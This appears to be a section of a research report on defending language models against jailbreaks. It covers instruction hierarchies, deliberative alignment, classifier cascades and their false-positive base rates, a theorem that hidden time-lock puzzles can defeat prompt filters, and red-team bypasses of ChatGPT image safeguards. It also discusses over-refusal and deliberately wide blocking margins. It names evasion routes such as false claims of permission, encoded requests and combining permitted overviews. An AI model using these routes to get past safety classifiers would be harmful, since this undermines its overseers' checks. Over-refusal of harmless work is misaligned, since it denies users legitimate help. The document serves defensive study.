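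According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicting instructions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For example, a system prompt might limit the model to cooking questions while the user tells it to drop all limits, and the correct answer stays on cooking. The 2026 paper also lists three gaps in published training recipes. None has more than three or four instruction levels, penalises serious violations more than trivial ones during training, or tests every pair of levels against each other.

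The hierarchy is well suited to countering prompt injection and jailbreaks that simply order a model to ignore its rules. It probably does little about false claims of permission, because the user is saying that a rule doesn't apply, not giving an instruction that conflicts with it. The hierarchy can also cause a new kind of mistake, in which the model ignores a harmless request because it treats it as an attempt to override the developer.

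### Deliberative alignment

In ordinary refusal training, a model learns the rules indirectly, from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, has a model use them to reason about a request, and records the reasoning and the answer. It then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the request, reasoning and answer. This teaches the model to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scores the answers. People don't have to write or label any of these examples.

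In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the message, detects the trick, considers the policy and refuses. In 2023, Wei and colleagues called for safeguards as capable as the models they protect. This example comes close, because the model uses the same ability to decode the request and to check it.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT's jailbreaks and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts. It found that o1 was better at balancing resistance to jailbreaks with answering legitimate questions. But o1 differed from the other models in more than its safety training, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of learning the rules from the benefit of reasoning itself. The method also adds computing time to every answer.

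There is some evidence that training models on safety reasoning changes more than the wording of their refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models with eight or nine billion parameters. Training on reasoning that justified a safety decision produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation in all three models. However, no method achieved all three desired results: refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers could correct with small edits.

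### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning time more directly by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without any extra training against the attacks. On tasks with clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while an attacker tries to force a wrong answer, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions.

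They also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers had to find 20 working prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
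| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

With 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by a fifth, so the middle three are indistinguishable. The drop in the chance of success per attempt, from about 9% at the lowest level to about 4% at the highest, is probably real. That helps, but a person can still make 23 attempts in an afternoon, and a program can make them much faster.

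Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 25 attempts to get information relevant to a harmful request. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned, often by asking for the same general information without the sign of bad intent. They attribute this to the grader, which marked some answers as harmful even though OpenAI's policy allowed them. That is a fair objection to the success rate, but a model that reasons carefully about a policy will still give an answer that is useful for harm if the policy permits it.

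Reasoning also creates new weaknesses. Attackers can try to make a model think less, although a provider can watch for unusually short reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them consistently less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning steps. A longer chain of thought has more places where forbidden detail might appear, so a product that shows the chain of thought has to protect both it and the answer.

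The benefit of extra reasoning seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helped most in models that were already robust, for instance because of adversarial training. The effect can be large in newer models too. In Cisco's 2026 tests, turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of longer attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests. To measure this, researchers give it requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many it refuses. XSTest, FalseReject and EvoRefuse are test sets for this.

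*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains over-refusal as a side effect of how models learn to refuse. Harmful training examples also contain harmless cues, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, and the model learns to associate those with refusing. More refusal training can strengthen these associations along with the useful ones. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that strengthening refusal inside a model also affects harmless requests.

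Because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of refusing harmless ones can make most refusals mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly refuses 950 and wrongly refuses 9,990, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Making the model more cautious would catch at most 50 more harmful requests, and each percentage point added to the 1% rate would block another 9,990 harmless ones.

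A model that gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones can become both more resistant to bypasses and more helpful, as o1 apparently did. A trade-off between the two is hardest to avoid for dual-use requests, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send exactly the same words. Defences added after training involve a similar trade-off. Mia and colleagues found that these defences could substantially increase over-refusal and delay, and that the effect varied a lot between models and attacks.

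### Safe completions

OpenAI addresses the dual-use problem by judging whether the reply is safe instead of whether the user seems malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) worded a technical question about setting off fireworks material in two ways and gave both to o3. The model refused the suspicious-sounding version and fully answered the neutral one, although both asked for the same information. A model trained on safe completions gives the harmless part of an answer and withholds the dangerous detail. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.

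Training begins with examples of three kinds of reply, which are a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply with

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both factors run from 0 to 1. A complete recipe for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, and earns 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

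The formula can also score a reply with a minor violation above a fully safe one. For example, a reply that scores 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness would earn 0.72, more than the safe overview. How much this matters depends on how harshly the safety grader marks small violations.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one on refusals and one on safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a weaker comparison because those models differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of answers to 2,000 of the prompts.

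| Model | Replies that reviewers rated safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

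These results support the claim that safe completions ease the trade-off, though by less than the headline gains suggest. In the matched comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a suitable alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two while still refusing if it adds advice or an alternative. On harmless and dual-use prompts, where over-refusal is a problem, the gains were small but statistically significant. The matched safe-completion model also gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think these were probably low in severity, as one would expect if the reward allows small violations.

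The prompts came from ordinary users, not from attackers adapting to the new method. An attacker might collect several permitted overviews and combine them into something more specific, and the reward model would be unlikely to penalize this because it scores only the final response to a prompt. Attackers also still benefit from hiding their purpose, because under OpenAI's policy the model should refuse to give even general information when a user states a clear intent to do harm.

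Other researchers have tried to make refusals more useful while keeping them firm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests the model refuses, but steers the model towards explanations and safe alternatives. This makes a refusal less frustrating, but a security professional who needs the withheld detail still does not get it.

### What training achieves in current models

OpenAI has measured how often its models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. It reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover many kinds of behavior, from tone to honesty, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the models resist jailbreaks.

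More specific results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra had a much higher refusal rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol's CyberGym results with the product's blocking switched off suggest that its training gave almost no protection against OpenAI's best universal jailbreak, and that the product's other layers provided nearly all of it.

### The Model Spec revision of October 2026

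OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version of the Model Spec whose safety section was meant to cover every reason for the company's models to refuse a request. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did this because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

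OpenAI's Model Spec update affects restricted content less than it might appear to. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. Much of what OpenAI removed was guidance on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also notes. The core values matter most for requests that are neither firmly prohibited nor plainly harmless, such as dual-use questions.

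The argument for relying on values is that rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. A model that has learned why a rule exists may recognise the same danger in a request that looks nothing like its training examples, which would reduce mismatched generalisation. OpenAI made a similar argument for deliberative alignment, and reported that o1 generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. However, o1 had learned from written safety specifications, so its results are good evidence for teaching models to reason about rules but weaker evidence that broad values would work as well.

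Judgment also gives a persuasive user more to argue with, because a model that weighs intentions and consequences has to consider the user's story, which a model applying a flat ban can ignore. Under the new Spec, models should treat earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what people want, and one fraudster in Cisco Talos' logs had already stored a false claim of permission in an assistant's memory. Zaremba and colleagues' results also support this concern about judgment, since longer reasoning helped with clear rules but not with ambiguous ones. Mowshowitz adds that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases, which are the ones a jailbreaker would choose.

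For weapons and other subjects behind firm limits, the revision probably changes little either way. For cybersecurity and similar fields, the evidence so far seems stronger for the danger from false stories than for the hoped-for gain on unfamiliar requests. Attackers already use such stories, and OpenAI has not yet shared results from the new training methods it is exploring. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A fair test would be to train the same model on each version, then attack both with unfamiliar disguises and false justifications.

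## Classifiers that check messages and replies

A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal training may still fail against a classifier, because the classifier is a separate program that does not have to follow the user's instructions. For example, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 mostly failed once the company turned on the product's blocking. Anthropic has published the most detail about building such classifiers, starting with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

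### From written rules to a blocked reply

The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and what it should let through. For chemical weapons, the rules block help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals. They permit explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the rules on what to permit, a classifier would probably learn to flag chemistry in general.

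To get training examples, the developers next give the rules to a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests. It writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software then translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including attacks that run over several messages. Outside contractors supply ordinary harmless requests.

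The classifiers are language models too, and the developers retrain them on the labelled examples. The input classifier reads the whole message and classifies it once. The output classifier has a harder task, because a chatbot displays its reply while generating it. After each token, the classifier has to estimate from the text so far whether the complete reply will be harmful. The labels apply to complete replies, so a reply with two harmless paragraphs followed by harmful instructions counts as harmful from its first word.

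Sharma and colleagues handle this by changing the score during training. At first, each token's estimate p counts separately. The training then shifts gradually to the highest estimate so far:

score after T tokens = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T).

This matches how the product works, since a single high estimate stops a reply and that can't be undone. The classifier therefore learns to give a high estimate only when the evidence is strong.

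The developers still have to choose a threshold, the score above which the product blocks a message or reply. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Under one limit, refusals on a public collection of longer conversations could rise by no more than half a percentage point. Lower thresholds would have caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless messages.

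The output classifier updates its score with every token, and the product cuts the reply off once the score crosses the threshold. This cutoff can fail even when the classifier is right. During Anthropic's red-teaming, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

### The results from 2025

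The best-known figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from two different versions of the system. One was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it in a bug bounty with prizes of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic conservatively estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a central estimate of 4,720.

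Participants had to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports did this for all ten. Many of the better reports did well by exploiting the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points for their length.

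However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. The updated version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

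The 4.4% success rate is for prompts written in advance, some of them designed to get around classifiers. It doesn't measure how well the system resists people who keep adapting their attacks. Anthropic got some evidence on that in February 2025, when it opened a demo about chemical weapons to the public for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

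The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, which is help a criminal would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have retrained the classifiers and investigated repeat offenders.

### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the older design. The classifier that reads only the request can miss a harmful request whose parts are scattered through harmless material, and the one that reads only the reply can miss coded language that makes sense only alongside the question. The paper replaces them with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together as the model writes. This took 50% more compute than the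 older pair, so much of the later work went into reducing the compute needed.

The main reduction in compute came from a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a fast first classifier that picks out topics such as biology for closer checking. In Anthropic's final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which adds up the chat model's activations using learned weights. The probe needs very little extra compute because the chat model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

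The table compares the four systems they tested. A "high-risk" jailbreak is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
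| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

The newer design clearly uses much less compute, but its gain in security is less certain because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four, so finding only one could be partly luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty's terms during the series of tests.

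Most of the reported drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, doesn't come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design with the thresholds they used for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

A system that passes a bounty may also still have a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that automated search has also evaded classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed.

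### Why most blocked messages may be harmless

When harmful requests are rare, most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes, as can most of a model's refusals. Suppose 10 messages in every million are harmful. The table compares two classifier settings at that rate.

| Per million messages | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages stopped | 9.5 | 9.9 |
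| Harmful messages missed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Harmless messages blocked | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of blocked messages that are harmful | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The stricter setting stops 0.4 more harmful messages and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 22,500 for each extra harmful message it stops. In general, if a share h of messages is harmful, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of blocked messages that are harmful is

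hc ÷ [hc + (1 − h)f].

When very few messages are harmful, nearly all blocked messages are false positives. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth therefore makes the share of blocked messages that are harmful almost ten times as large, while catching 99% of harmful messages instead of 95% barely changes that share.

Still, the stricter setting misses only a fifth as many harmful messages. That might justify 9,000 extra mistakes if the topic is nerve agents, but hardly if it is rude limericks. This is one reason for a provider to use a separate classifier for each subject, with its own threshold.

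The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's production system, which refuses about 500 messages in a million. If only 10 in a million were harmful, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes. The 10 is an assumption, though, and a higher share of harmful messages would lower that minimum.

An average false positive rate also doesn't show who gets blocked, which is mostly people whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. Suppose 1% of messages are about chemistry and all the false positives are among them. A false positive rate of 0.1% across all messages then means that the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of chemistry messages.

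### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately chose a strict setting for Fable 5, and admitted in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic says it made the safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless, much larger than for any earlier launch.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that requests scoring above 0.8 are mostly harmful. If the product blocks at 0.8, a jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score to 0.7 gets it through. Blocking at 0.5 stops that jailbreak, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The margin between the two thresholds also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve, because one that gets only slightly past the classifier will often unlock something the provider blocked only as a precaution.

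The four categories of cybersecurity request that Anthropic uses for Fable 5 show where it wants the classifiers to draw these lines.

| Category | Further examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Hiding malware from antivirus software; attacks on the internet's routing | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Gaining extra access rights on a system; security tests of payment networks or industrial controls | Block until there are better controls on who gets access |
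| Low-risk dual use | Listing a company's public services; testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Reviewing system logs; responding to an attack; studying for a security certificate | Allow, and treat most blocks as false positives |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection and moving data out of a network. It still blocks requests for them because the potential harm is high and attackers use these techniques often. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games or captcha solving, although other classifiers cover some of these.

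Anthropic blocks the whole high-risk category, so false claims of permission should be of little use, even though they got past many refusals in Cisco Talos' logs. However, penetration testers who do have permission can't get through by saying so.

Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, which softens the effect of blocking. People with harmless requests usually still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, while people with harmful requests get at most what Opus 4.8 can produce and does not refuse. This makes a wide margin more tolerable, but it helps less for people who chose Fable 5 because their work was too hard for the older model.

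Forrester's figure for these handovers, under 5% of sessions, isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their system, because a session counts if even one message is blocked. If a session has 20 messages and each has an independent 0.25% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are especially hard to tell apart.

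After the June 2026 recall, Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier, which now flags more harmless coding requests than before. The company loosened its biology safeguards on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this change cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users should notice the change most when they ask about lab results or symptoms, or want help learning biology.

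Such a large cut could sacrifice little protection if nearly all the old handovers were mistakes, which the base-rate arithmetic makes likely. But the 85% figure measures only handovers, not how many dangerous biology requests the new version misses. Those misses could increase without visibly changing the total number of handovers.

### When layers multiply

Anthropic says that none of its safeguards is a perfect defence alone and that it relies on the combination. Suppose refusal training fails against 10% of attacks and a classifier fails against 5%. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

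0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Now suppose the classifier misses 40% of the attacks that get past the model. The share becomes

0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4%,

which is eight times as many. The classifier's overall failure rate can still be 5%, provided it misses only about 1.1% of the attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

Layers often fail together because attackers look for prompts that get past all of them, and classifiers with similar training are likely to have similar blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and a classifier, even though all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The chat model's activations therefore seem to provide information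 that a second text classifier does not.

The 2025 paper reports attack success rates as layers were added one at a time. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against the ordinary model. These starting rates are low because many participants had reworded the questions, which often made the answers less harmful. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the earlier layers. Testing whether the layers' failures were independent would also require the output classifier's failure rate on attacks that the other layers had stopped.

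The second stage of a cascade reads only what the first stage flags, so failures don't multiply in this way. A harmful exchange that the probe never flags will get through however good the second classifier is. The number of false alarms, however, shrinks at each stage. In Anthropic's production system, the probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 exchanges in a million, and the second stage reduces that to about 500. The developers can therefore set the probe's threshold very low, which they need to do so that it misses few harmful exchanges.

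### A theoretical limit on filters

Better training data can't remove every weakness of a filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that is much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of coded message that is quick to write but takes a long time to open. The author multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, picks a random number r, and derives the key to the message from

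r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing by n. Without p and q, the only known way to compute this is to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The author can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the author needs only a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion squarings.

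In the proof, the attacker locks a forbidden request inside such a puzzle. A program that writes innocent messages normally makes its choices with random numbers, and the attacker replaces these numbers with the puzzle and the locked request. The model recovers both from the resulting message, takes the time to open the puzzle, and answers the request. The filter doesn't have enough time to open the puzzle, so it can't tell the message from an innocent one.

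The theorem assumes that

- secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have not proved;
- the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings during use;
- there are many different innocent messages, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through;
- someone has built the model to look for these puzzles and obey what is inside.

The last assumption is the hardest to apply to real products. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

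The assumption about speed is realistic, because a provider would struggle to pay for a filter as powerful as the model on every message and would also need to make sure the filter itself was safe. Ball and colleagues can drop this assumption if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use. In those cases even a filter more powerful than the model fails, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker.

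This result is about filters that check prompts. A filter that checks replies has an easier task, because if the model answers the hidden request with a plain bomb recipe, the recipe is in the text being checked. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model, but it depends on a kind of harm that no one can quickly recognise from the text. Their suggested example is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Much of what chat products restrict is easier to recognise, though the purpose of dual-use code may not be.

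Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe using only filters outside it. This is close to the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues called for in 2023, and it has some practical support from Sharma and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. The theorem doesn't cover the probe in Anthropic's newer system, because the probe reads the model's activations as the model works. If the model unpacked a hidden request, signs of it might appear in those activations. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often real filters fail, so the measured results are a better guide to current products.

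### The release pause of November 2026

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had become much faster at finding weaknesses in its own classifiers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met its goal of building a red-teaming method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. The comparison used bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September.

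In November the company published results for an automated system called Anvil, apparently the same one. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. In one of the bounties, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anvil also got past the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. An outside attacker would have to build a comparable system and keep it running without losing access, but these results make long bounties with few findings look less reassuring.

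In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches.

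Johnson's article merges the release pause with Anthropic's separate decision to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that the main reasons for the pretraining delay were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The release pause is about the classifiers, and its length depends on when they improve rather than on a fixed number of weeks.

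A classifier that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, even if it misses the same share of attacks. A stronger model can give more dangerous help, and the jailbreak tax tends to be lower for stronger models, so each miss may do more harm. Anthropic could compensate by widening the safety margin again, but that would block many more harmless requests. For now it has chosen to delay the models, which Amodei acknowledges has significant downsides.

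## Bypasses of ChatGPT's image generation

ChatGPT can also produce restricted content as images. These are harder to screen in advance than text replies because a user's prompt describes only a small part of what the image will show.

### From a message to a picture

A chat product usually makes a picture in two steps. The language model works out what the user wants and writes a request to an image model, often adding details the user never mentioned. The image model then draws the picture. In the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, the system can also search the web and make several pictures from one message.

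OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) describes checks at three points. Classifiers screen the request before it reaches the image model. A safety model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules then checks all input to the image model, including any uploaded photo. The same safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Any of these checks can block the picture.

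OpenAI tested ChatGPT's image generation with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and worked out which results the checks would have caught. An automated grader judged the pictures by the consensus of ten verdicts. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
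| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of forbidden pictures caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode made fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, much as safe completions do for text. But the checks caught a smaller share of the forbidden pictures it did make, so forbidden pictures got through for about the same proportion of requests. The model had probably already dealt with the blatant requests, which left the checks with the harder cases.

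The two checks failed almost independently in thinking mode. The request check missed 52.2% of the forbidden pictures and the image check missed 23.1%. If the failures were fully independent, both checks would have missed 12.0% of the pictures, and the actual share was 12.5%. An attacker can improve on those odds by writing a message with nothing objectionable in it, which leaves only the image check to bypass. Among the forbidden pictures that the request check missed, the image check also missed 17% in standard mode (27 of 156) and 24% in thinking mode (58 of 242).

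A harmless-looking message can produce a forbidden picture because the models have to fill in whatever the message leaves out. A request for a still from a crime series, for example, doesn't specify how much blood to show. As with text, the same request can also produce an acceptable picture one time and a forbidden one the next. An edit that is harmless for one uploaded photo may break the rules for another, so OpenAI's next version, Images 2.5, analyses the photo and the requested edit together.

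Pictures can also contain written instructions. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to review infographics and similar images from Images 2.0, and the expert found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI now applies a version of its biological-risk policy to all of the image model's inputs and outputs.

### The Mindgard case

Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing of AI systems, had bypassed ChatGPT's image guardrails before the case that made the news. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), in February 2026 Mindgard described a way to get nude pictures from ChatGPT, and then put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed the prompt slightly and kept getting similar pictures.

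In May Mindgard reported a different technique to OpenAI. It used a slightly altered version of a popular, harmless prompt that never stated what the picture should show. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, produced pictures of severe injuries and dead women, some of them sexualised. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a computer science professor at Lancaster University, was most concerned that the model had generated this content without being asked to.

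Mindgard at first received only an automated reply, according to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, and OpenAI acted only after Mindgard went to the BBC. The BBC reviewed some of the pictures (IBTimes UK, 2026), and its story was out by 18 June. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), published that day, reports that OpenAI said it had looked into the problem and added safeguards against this type of request. OpenAI also said its protection has several layers, combining automated moderation with human review. Mindgard said it then found other ways around the new safeguards.

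The BBC's review is strong evidence that the technique produced such pictures. How often it did so is less clear, because these accounts describe examples and give no success rate. The claim that small changes defeated OpenAI's fix also comes from Mindgard, which benefits commercially when people worry about weak guardrails. OpenAI announced its safeguards only after the BBC took up the story, but it may have started work on them earlier.

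In July Mindgard told Axios that the same prompt worked on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok refused the prompt every time Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which is plausible but makes the claim hard to disprove. If Mindgard is right, the weakness is not specific to OpenAI's filters.

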